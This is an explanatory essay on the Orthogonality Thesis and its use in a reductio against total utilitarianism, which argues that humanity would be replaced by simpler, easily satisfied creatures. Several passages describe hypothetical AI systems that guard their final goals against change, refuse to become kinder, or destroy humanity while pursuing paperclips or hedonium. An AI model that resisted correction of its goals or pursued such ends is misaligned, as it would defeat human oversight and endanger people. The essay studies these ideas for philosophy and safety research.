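# The Orthogonality Thesis, Trivial Utility Functions and the Argument for Replacing Humans with Simpler Creatures

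## The argument, its source and the terms it uses

The Orthogonality Thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in a discussion of artificial agents, and it comes up mostly in debates about what goals advanced AI systems might have. In 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum for essays on rationality and AI, writing under the name Ghatanathoah, used it to argue against total utilitarianism, the moral view that one ought to bring about the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. If a creature can want anything, then some possible creatures want things that take very few resources to supply, and a total utilitarian seems obliged to kill humanity and make those creatures instead.

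The thesis appears late in the post, in a passage of a few sentences. Ghatanathoah starts from the fact that human beings have many complicated needs and that a human life goes well only if it meets a good number of them. Creatures with simpler needs would give more worthwhile lives for the same effort. These might be happy cows, or paperclip maximisers, a stock example of agents whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The last candidate is a creature "whose only desire is to live for one second and then die". If someone made one and killed it a second later, it would have had everything it wanted out of life. Ghatanathoah remarks, with some sarcasm, that a total utilitarian ought to count this as an enormous gain.

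The remark is a reply to people who accept total utilitarianism and are prepared to defend its best-known awkward implication, the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have a trillion units in total, while eleven trillion people with a tenth of a unit each have 1.1 trillion. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who named the Repugnant Conclusion, argued that it is hard to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives one of his arguments, which starts from the premise that adding worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse.

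Defenders often add that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. It may have plenty of joys and griefs, with the joys slightly ahead, and a person would still choose to live it. Ghatanathoah objects that this defence assumes the huge population is human, which total utilitarianism does not require. If creatures with any desires whatever are possible, the eleven trillion could be beings with no joys or griefs that we would recognise, and the defence no longer helps.

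Ghatanathoah opposes this result with a principle from the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed in 2012 that morality should exist. Hanson meant that there should be creatures who know what is moral and act on it, so we should reject a moral theory if it requires such creatures, in ordinary circumstances, to wipe themselves out. He was arguing against a form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, based on the idea that a new person's suffering counts against creating them while their happiness does not count in favour. *The Value of Life*, a blog reply from April 2012, sides with him against anti-natalism but finds his formal argument unconvincing, and relies instead on the plain judgement that lives people do not regret are good. In 2013 Ghatanathoah applied Hanson's principle to a theory that is usually criticised for favouring too many people.

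The post argues that total utilitarianism is false because it implies something nobody should accept, that one ought to kill humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy. This is the replacement conclusion, which Ghatanathoah calls the Genocidal Conclusion. On a smaller scale, the same reasoning would permit killing one person with a good life ahead of them to create another whose life would go slightly better. Ghatanathoah also reaches the replacement conclusion through three cases in which non-human or amoral newcomers join a human population and gradually take over its resources. The argument from the one-second creature is shorter and simpler, but it leaves most of its assumptions unstated.

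### The terms

Several words in the argument have technical senses that differ from their everyday ones, and two have more than one technical sense.

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on their likely results. A shopper comparing prices and a chess program are both agents. Intelligence, in this debate, means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are good. A burglar who works out when a house will be empty, which window is weakest and how long the police will take shows intelligence in this sense.

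An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as a means to something else. If someone saves money to visit her sister, and wants to see her sister for no further reason, the money is an instrumental goal and the visit is a final goal. Most of what agents do is instrumental, so observers can easily misread their final goals. For example, two people may both be saving money, one to visit a sister and the other to buy a boat.

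A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent's choices maximise the expected number, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*), where *u*(*o*) is the number for outcome *o* and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome given the action. For example, a hiker's utility function might assign 10 to a dry day in the mountains, 0 to a wet one and 6 to a day at home. If the chance of rain is one half, going to the mountains has an expected value of 5, so she stays at home. If the chance falls to three in ten, the expected value rises to 7, so she goes.

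The imaginary creatures in the post have very simple utility functions. A paperclip maximiser's can be the number of paperclips in the world. The one-second creature's can assign 1 to the outcome in which it lives for one second and then dies, and 0 to everything else.

The numbers in a utility function are decision utility, also called von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and they represent an agent's choices. Well-being is how well a life goes for the one living it, and an agent can choose something that lowers her own well-being. Suppose a nurse volunteers for a miserable month in an epidemic ward because she thinks it right. Her choice shows that the month ranks above the alternatives in her utility function, yet it may well be a bad month for her. Ghatanathoah added a footnote on this distinction to the post after an exchange with a reader who had taken "utility" in the decision-theoretic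 sense. The footnote uses "E-utility" for well-being, which is what the argument is about, and gives a similar example in which someone who accepts harm to herself for moral reasons gains decision utility and loses E-utility.

Total utilitarianism combines the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of the well-being in them, with a duty to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, explains that utilitarians agree on promoting the sum when the number of people who will ever exist is fixed. The total view also implies that adding people with good lives makes the world better. Suppose a family of four, each with a well-being of 10, is deciding whether to have another child, and that with the child all five would have 9. The sum would rise from 40 to 45, so on the total view the larger family is the better outcome,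 other things equal, although each of the original four would be slightly worse off.

A reductio, short for *reductio ad absurdum*, refutes a claim by deriving something unacceptable from it. For example, if there were a largest whole number, adding one to it would give a larger whole number, which is a contradiction, so there is no largest whole number. In ethics the unacceptable result is usually a moral verdict rather than a contradiction, so an opponent can choose to accept it. Ghatanathoah's reductio relies on a moral verdict.

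### Two meanings of "maximise utility"

The phrase "maximise utility" can describe an agent or state a duty, and the passage about the one-second creature switches from the first use to the second within a couple of sentences.

An agent maximises utility when its choices maximise the expected value of its own utility function. A paperclip maximiser that melts down a city to make wire does this, and so does the hiker when she stays at home. The utility function need not take account of anyone's well-being, including the agent's own, and calling an agent a utility maximiser does not imply approval.

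A moral theory may also tell everyone to maximise utility, where "utility" means the sum of well-being across all creatures. In judging how the melted city changes that sum, a total utilitarian would count what the inhabitants lose. She would count a gain for the paperclip maximiser only if more paperclips make its own life go better.

The one-second creature maximises utility in the first sense by dying after one second. Its utility function gives it no reason to want more such creatures, since it cares only about its own second. A total utilitarian, who maximises utility in the second sense, does have a reason to produce them by the trillion. Ghatanathoah's scenario therefore differs from the more familiar worry about a paperclip maximiser, a powerful machine that might destroy humanity in pursuit of its own goal, because the killers in the replacement argument are humans who believe they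 are doing their duty.

### The premises

To get from the possibility of strange creatures to a duty to make room for them, the argument needs six premises.

- P1 (Possibility): A creature can have any utility function, including one that a single second of life followed by death satisfies completely.
- P2 (Welfare): A creature that gets what its utility function ranks highest has a good life.
- P3 (Comparison): The good in such a life is large, on a scale that also measures human well-being.
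- P4 (Addition): Creating such lives improves the world in proportion to the sum of the well-being in them.
- P5 (Efficiency): Such lives yield more well-being per unit of resources than human lives do.
- P6 (Duty): One ought to produce the best available outcome, even by killing.
- Conclusion: One ought to kill humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

P1 introduces the creature. P2 moves from a claim about its desires to a claim about how well its life goes, which is the step from decision utility to well-being. P3 puts that life on the same scale as a human one. Without a common scale, P5 would be meaningless, because the yields per unit of resources from two kinds of creature can be compared only if they are measured in the same units.

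An invented example shows how the middle premises work together. Suppose a human life contains a million units of well-being and uses resources that could make fifty million one-second creatures. If each creature's second is worth one unit, replacing the human loses one million units and gains fifty million. If each second is worth only a hundredth of a unit, the creatures add half a million units and the exchange is a loss. The fewer resources each creature uses, the smaller the good in P3 can be while still making the exchange a gain.

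The fifty million count as an improvement only because of P4, the premise that well-being in newly created lives adds to the value of the world in the same way as well-being in existing lives. Up to this point the argument only ranks outcomes, so somebody could agree that the world full of one-second creatures is better but deny that anyone must bring it about. P6 adds the obligation. It also explains why the conclusion involves killing humans and not merely breeding the new creatures on spare land. Humans use resources that would produce more value elsewhere, and under P6 their deaths matter only for their effect on the total. Ghatanathoah allows that people might have to stay on as caretakers. In a version of the argument about animals, total utilitarians should want just enough humans to run the infrastructure that keeps a vast number of drugged, contented animals alive, and should look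 forward to machines replacing those humans.

P4 and P6 are the two parts of total utilitarianism, applied to this case. P2 belongs to the theory of well-being, and P3 to the study of interpersonal comparison, which means measuring one individual's well-being against another's. P5 is a claim about the resources needed and what they yield. The Orthogonality Thesis supplies only P1. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents "pursuing any kind of goal". This is a claim about which minds are possible, and it doesn't address whether reaching the goal would be good for the agent or whether anybody should build such an agent.

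The conclusion follows only from the six premises together, so anyone who finds it unacceptable must reject at least one of them, but the reductio alone doesn't show which. Ghatanathoah keeps the orthogonality thesis and rejects P4. The post goes on to recommend a view on which adding lives worth living can make the world worse, even if it slightly benefits everyone who already existed. On this view, the kind of creature one creates also matters, not just how much well-being it will have.

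## What the Orthogonality Thesis says and the case for it

P1, the premise that a creature can have any utility function, is a stronger claim than the Orthogonality Thesis it is based on. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", but his statement of the thesis includes the qualification "more or less", so he allows that a few combinations of the two may be impossible. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. One point is a brilliant machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another is a dim machine with the same goal. Bostrom thinks nearly any combination is possible because an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal.

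He suspects that people resist the idea because they have only met human minds, which are very alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had the same structure and the same types of cell. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or its young because it had evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

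### The qualifications

Complex goals need memory. A thermostat can store a target temperature but not a goal such as settling a border dispute fairly, so an agent with very low intelligence and very complex goals may be impossible.

A goal must also affect the agent's decisions. If a programmer stores the words "protect the whales" in a chess program, but the part that picks moves never reads them, the program does not have that goal. To have it, the program would need to work out how its choices affect whales, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence.

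Bostrom's last qualification is that an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid can exist, but it may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

None of this excludes the one-second creature. Its goal requires very little memory and hardly any decisions. Like the mind that wants to be stupid, it soon leaves the graph, but P1 only requires that it exist for one second.

Stuart Armstrong goes further in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, and concedes that it is false if "taken literally". One of his counterexamples uses Gödel statements, which are true statements that a given consistent and sufficiently rich set of mathematical axioms cannot prove. He imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Each gain in intelligence changes the statement it has to prove. Armstrong therefore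 excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up.

### Why intelligence and not rationality

Some philosophers use "rational" to mean more than being good at getting what one wants, and consider certain desires irrational in themselves. Bostrom cites Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he will suffer and mind it like anyone else when Tuesday comes.

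Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner who compares surgeons, books the painful operation for a Tuesday and arranges a lift home. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this skill at planning, because it determines what an agent can do to the world. He argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

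This choice of word makes the thesis narrower and easier to defend. Someone who believes that no fully rational being would want only one second of life can accept everything Bostrom claims. She can also accept P1, which requires only that such a creature be possible, not that it be rational.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Bostrom's own version is only about what is possible. In a footnote, he adds that although most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal.

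Armstrong narrows the thesis to highly intelligent agents, which he says can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from the goals he has excluded. He ignores less intelligent agents because one can always make an agent stupider. He also doesn't claim that an agent could keep its goal as its intelligence rises. For agents that people could build, he defends only the weaker statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. In an earlier draft that he posted on LessWrong, also called *General purpose intelligence*, he made the stronger claim that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any goal.

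Arbital also gives a stronger form of the thesis, which says that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than the goal itself. If making paperclips is a manageable problem, a paperclip maximiser need not be inefficient or contorted. In the discussion under the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, suggested a rough test of whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, preferred a stricter test, in which the gap in efficiency shrinks towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. Yudkowsky was 99% confident of the thesis. Christiano thought that was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though on that weaker reading he would call the thesis at least "very likely".

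None of these versions is a claim about which goals are common or easy to produce. The name can mislead, because statisticians often call uncorrelated quantities orthogonal. A bridge player can know that a hand of thirteen spades is possible without knowing how often it is dealt. Bostrom separately claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values, and that claim needs its own evidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis in the modest sense that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular.

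The replacement argument needs slightly more than bare possibility, because people can have a duty to make the creatures only if they can be made. It doesn't need a claim about how likely the creatures' goals are, because people would choose those goals on purpose.

### Hume on reason and desire

The oldest argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume divides reasoning into two kinds, one about abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and the other about causes and effects. He argues that neither kind can move anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes, and the sum by itself gives him no reason to do anything. Learning that one thing causes another also doesn't move a person to act if she is indifferent to both.

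Hume concludes that reason alone never produces an action. It cannot prevent one either, because only an opposing impulse can hold back a desire, and reason alone cannot produce one. This is why he calls reason "the slave of the passions".

He adds that a desire does not represent the world, so it cannot be false. People may call it unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief or when the person picks means that will not work. For example, a man who craves a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops craving it once he learns that it isn't. But someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratch on his finger need not be making either mistake.

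Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things about what is good, and that these beliefs would motivate it accordingly. If Hume is right, the agent could hold the beliefs without being motivated by them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) calls Hume's view the dominant one but lists prominent opponents, among them Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon. They hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself. For example, a person's belief that she ought to keep a promise can be enough to move her to keep it.

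Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he describes three ways this could happen. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produce. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, and its builders could still make it pursue a given goal.

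The Humean argument removes an obstacle to the thesis, but it does not show that a capable mind is possible for every goal. Arbital draws a comparison with minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. One could argue that every judgement has causes, so different causes could produce a mind that prefers paperclips to curing cancer. The same reasoning would allow a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but we would expect that mind to be bad at many other things, because wrong sums lead to wrong predictions. A defender of the thesis has to show that strange preferences do not impair a mind in the same way.

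### Making paperclips for pay

Arbital's main argument is a thought experiment in which rich aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble thinking about how to earn the money. They would need to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a lot of them. They would still eat and sleep, because they couldn't make many paperclips otherwise, and some of them would study metallurgy.

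Both questions are factual, and their answers don't depend on why someone asks them. Since people could do the necessary thinking for money, there seems to be no reason why an agent could not do it just as well and act on whichever plan yields the most paperclips, wanting paperclips only for their own sake.

A competent paperclip maximiser would study electromagnetism even if it had no curiosity. If people can see that electromagnetism is useful for making paperclips, the maximiser would see it too, and would study it for that reason. This answers the objection that a mind with such a narrow interest would fall behind for lack of curiosity.

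The argument shows that a goal that is manageable as a means is also manageable as an end, provided that having it as an end creates no difficulties of its own. It does not cover impossible goals, since money does not help with those. The proviso is the weakest part of the argument. A paid worker wants the money for familiar human reasons that keep her interested for years, whereas a paperclip maximiser has to keep its goal without those reasons.

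Arbital argues that an agent would want to protect its goal. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he could foresee the murders. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become kinder because its kinder successor would make fewer paperclips. Even with this motive, an agent might need a lot of effort to protect its goal. Christiano imagined powerful agents with many internal processes, some of which would spread and undermine the overall goal unless the agent kept working to stop them. An agent with simple values might need less effort to do this. He thought such a problem was much more likely to undermine human values than the goal of making paperclips, which makes it a concern for AI safety but not a threat to the very simple creatures in the replacement argument.

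### AIXI

One kind of agent has goals that are separate from its intelligence by definition. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) described AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of its surroundings. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

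AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its percepts as a hypothesis about the world. It discards the programs that do not fit what has happened so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. It then compares policies, which are complete plans for how to act whatever happens. In simplified form, it follows the policy *p* with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *R*(*p*, *q*)

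where the sum runs over the remaining programs *q*, *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits, and *R*(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that policy *p* would collect if *q* were the true description of the world.

The goal appears only in *R*. Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one. The agent can pull one of two levers on a machine, and its percepts will show how many paperclips and staples come out.

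| | If the short program is true (weight 4) | If the long program is true (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lever A | 5 paperclips, 0 staples | 0 paperclips, 8 staples |
| Lever B | 2 paperclips, 3 staples | 4 paperclips, 0 staples |

If the reward is the number of paperclips, lever A scores 4 × 5 + 0 = 20 and lever B scores 4 × 2 + 4 = 12, so the agent pulls A. If the reward is the number of staples, A scores 0 + 8 = 8 and B scores 4 × 3 + 0 = 12, so it pulls B. The hypotheses, their weights and the forecasts in the table are the same in both cases.

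Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts. They proved that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the utility only very slightly. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might receive a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step would always earn it a larger reward.

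Wyeth and Hutter also allow histories that end, and the end of a history can be interpreted as the agent's death. A function that gives 1 to histories that stop after one second and 0 to all others meets their condition. So the formal theory of ideal agents covers the one-second creature's utility function without adjustment.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, states that no agent collects more reward than AIXI on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. Armstrong writes that AIXI is more successful than any other agent, up to a finite constant, but Hutter's own "HeavenHell" example shows that this is too strong. In the example there are two possible worlds. In each, one first action leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0, but the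 actions that lead to heaven and hell are swapped between the worlds. Whatever an uninformed agent does first, in one of the worlds it gets no reward after that, and its loss grows with the length of its life. The case for the Orthogonality Thesis needs only the result about average reward, because that result holds whichever rewards the worlds contain.

A more serious limitation is that nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation. Hutter designed a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, which outperforms any other agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per cycle. AIXI*tl*'s computing time is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, which is about 10^30 times *t* when *l* is only 100.

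AIXI is also limited in what it can want. Arbital points out that AIXI*tl* can care only about functions of its sensory data, and that it would be hard to make it care about creating large diamonds in the outside world. In the lever example, the agent wants percepts that show paperclips, so a convincing fake video would serve it equally well. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions are also defined over actions and percepts, so they don't remove this limitation.

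AIXI is therefore a counterexample to the claim that intelligence by its nature brings a particular goal with it. It does not settle whether a small, efficient mind can be divided in the same way. Christiano considered the case of agents with unlimited computing power the only robust argument for the thesis, and noted that it has no bearing on efficiency.

### From ideal agents to buildable ones

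Armstrong tries to close this gap in three stages: ideal agents, human-level agents that people could build, and superintelligent ones.

He begins with AIXI and then asks what could physically exist. Suppose an AIXI-like being were given some goal G and asked to design a machine that could run in our world and would pursue G as well as possible. The result would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G. The designer can be imaginary because only the design has to be physically possible. But the argument assumes what it is supposed to show, since the designer would fail, however clever it was, if no efficient machine with goal G were possible.

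Armstrong's stronger argument concerns what opponents of the thesis must believe. They must believe that, for some goal G, no efficient agent with that goal could ever exist. Then no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one, and a human society with vast resources and a million years to work on the problem would also fail. Even a wealthy society determined to achieve G could not do so itself, since a society can count as an agent too. That is very hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips.

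The simplest human-level case is a machine whose program contains an explicit utility function, which its builders can replace with another. Many systems, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate utility function, so Armstrong looks for other methods. Anyone able to copy a human brain into a computer could make an AI with any goal that some human has had, and those goals vary enormously. To extend the argument to goals no human has had, he considers what people do under threat. A man with a gun to his head will use all his intelligence to fill in forms or solve equations if the gunman tells him to. A programmer could build the gunman and the victim into one system, in which a simple component counts paperclips and punishes the rest whenever the count is too low. Armstrong concludes that we could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that a human can understand.

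Armstrong's informal test for whether an agent has a goal is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test, the gunman-and-victim machine has paperclips as its goal, even though the part that does the thinking only wants to avoid punishment. The test is good enough for predicting what the machine will do, but it is less helpful for P2, which depends on what would make the creature's life go well.

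Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the superintelligent stage, because the process that leads to superintelligence might favour some goals over others. He distinguishes "convergence", where every superintelligence that humans design ends up with one of a few goals, from the weaker "incompleteness", where there are large categories of goal that none of them can have.

Armstrong argues against convergence by pointing out that designers would be trying to prevent it. Someone who wants G will build a machine to pursue G and will take precautions if she suspects that its goals may drift, so convergence requires all such precautions to fail. He also proposes a way around the problem using an Oracle, his term for a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If an Oracle were connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could ask what each of its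 options would lead to and choose the one that best serves G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore say that Oracles are impossible, although every superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its own actions. A critic could reply that this ability may not be separable from the goals it developed with, and Armstrong does not prove that it is.

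He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker, and incompleteness alone would make the thesis false for agents that humans could build. But the replacement argument doesn't depend on this last stage, because none of its creatures has to be superintelligent. They include cows and beings that live for only one second, which have almost nothing to plan.

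## Objections to the thesis and evidence from trained AI systems

### Moral beliefs that motivate

If Hume's opponents are right that some moral beliefs can motivate action on their own, a machine clever enough to find out what is right might come to want it. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann that would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals to match. The essay discusses several objections and then puts the chance that the Orthogonality Thesis is true at about 50%.

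Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that the argument from moral realism requires that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that gives some idea of how many experts would accept it. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate the person who makes them. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists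 are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the real figure lower.

Dung argues that even internalism wouldn't make a superintelligent machine moral. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice but feel no motivation to do what she says people ought to do. A strict internalist has to deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong, and may say that she uses the word without fully meaning it, but she can still write the papers. Likewise, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had never really made the moral judgement, but this wouldn't stop it from planning. The example also fits one of the ways Bostrom thought the thesis could hold even if Hume's theory of motivation were false, since the machine would be extremely intelligent but lack the beliefs that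 motivate.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh this motivation. A machine need not be psychologically normal, and Bostrom had already allowed for an agent whose other desires outweigh its moral motivation.

The essay's argument also moves from a mind that is "super smart" to one that is "really rational", and Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays shows how the two may differ. The man already knows how much the pain will hurt and could learn nothing more about it by becoming more intelligent, so if he is irrational, it is because of what he cares about.

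A machine that did discover the true morality and act on it might not spare humanity either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if pleasure were the only good and everyone had a duty to maximise it, such a machine would have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into hedonium. Hedonium is the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are a poor use of matter by that standard, so we would die. This is very close to the replacement conclusion, with a machine carrying it out, so a total utilitarian can't escape Ghatanathoah's argument by supposing that intelligent beings are bound to become moral. Bostrom proposes a compromise that would leave us the Milky Way and turn the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium.

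### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis as Bostrom meant it but object to an argument that uses it to show that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument's other premise is that machines far more intelligent than humans are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon consider the argument invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the thesis, the word means skill at finding means to given ends, but in the other premise it means the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level.

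Müller and Cannon then try to use one sense of intelligence throughout the argument. In the narrow sense, game-playing programs are already superintelligent, but a chess program has no information about the world outside its board, so it is unclear how it would threaten anyone. In the broad sense, the machine should be able to think about its own goals, since people can. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask herself whether it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with every human ability could not do the same.

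Häggström agrees that the machine could ask the question, but he thinks it would answer using its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to care about ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It would normally keep its goal, for the same reason that it would refuse to become kinder.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that a machine that did so must have had a different goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this reply is partly circular. It assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible, which his opponents dispute.

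Müller and Cannon also object that defenders of the thesis are arbitrary about which thoughts they allow a machine. In their example, a superintelligent Go player realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but never that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that a machine may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence, for example, makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim about killing humans is false, all else being equal, and a clever machine will see that. If it means more suffering, the machine can see that the claim is true and have no reason to care.

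Dung defends the thesis by separating moral reasoning from moral motivation. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested, partly from evidence about the mental deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Dung replies that a machine could be the best moral philosopher in the world and still want only paperclips. This reply works if the learning Railton describes yields only moral knowledge. If learning to notice other people's interests usually brings some concern for them, training might tend to produce moral machines. Railton's suggestion would then be relevant to which minds are likely, though he does not claim that a superintelligent mind must be moral.

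Both Häggström and Dung assume that a rational agent has reason to protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny this. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. For example, a woman who loses interest in the cello and sells it isn't neglecting her musical ambitions, since by then she has none. The LessWrong discussion of the paper adds that an agent who thinks something is wrong may have a moral reason not to become someone who would do it. That could explain why Gandhi, in a thought experiment, refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. But people who expect a machine to protect its goal, whatever that goal is, can't rely on moral reasons, because they don't assume that there are any.

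The paper is about what rationality requires, whereas Häggström describes how a certain kind of machine would behave. If a program scores each action by the expected number of paperclips, rewriting its own goal is another action to score, and it usually scores low. The program will not choose it, whether or not choosing it would be irrational. Machines that work differently might drift from one goal to another, but they would still have had the first goal for a while.

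### Agents that change their goals to deal with others

Häggström allows one kind of exception. Suppose a more powerful machine can read the paperclip maximiser's program and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maximiser would rewrite its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

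Bostrom had listed related exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or delete part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, turn the idea about trust into an objection to one version of the thesis.

An invented example shows how a machine can gain by changing its own utility function. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it has. Alice's help would bring it ten paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would use up three of them. Once Alice has helped, the machine does better by keeping all ten, so she expects it to break the promise and doesn't help. Now suppose the machine changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts the same as losing five paperclips, and lets Alice see the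 change. After she helps, keeping the promise gives it a utility of 10 − 3 = 7 and breaking it gives only 10 − 5 = 5, so it will keep the promise. Alice knows this and helps. The machine ends up with seven paperclips instead of none, so the change is worthwhile even by its old utility function.

The machine can't get the same result by keeping its old goal and deciding to be honest, because Alice is responding to the goal itself. Miller and colleagues therefore expect agents to make such changes only when they care how others will treat them and others can at least partly observe their utility functions. Such changes can also backfire. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will both get nothing.

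Miller and colleagues use these cases to divide the Orthogonality Thesis into two claims. The strong thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. The weak thesis is that more or less every such combination is possible in at least one environment. A machine far more powerful than anything around it doesn't need to win anyone's trust and can keep the goal it started with. A machine with a few strong rivals will probably change its goal somewhat to win their trust. A more intelligent machine will find better changes to make, so its goal will depend partly on its intelligence, contrary to the strong thesis.

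An earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describes the extreme case, in which many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources and any that falls slightly behind dies. If giving more weight to being a good ally brings in more resources, each machine must give it as much weight as its neighbours do, and the weight left for paperclips shrinks towards zero. The survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function. They could prevent this by agreeing to limit the weight given to being a good ally, but each would have a reason to cheat.

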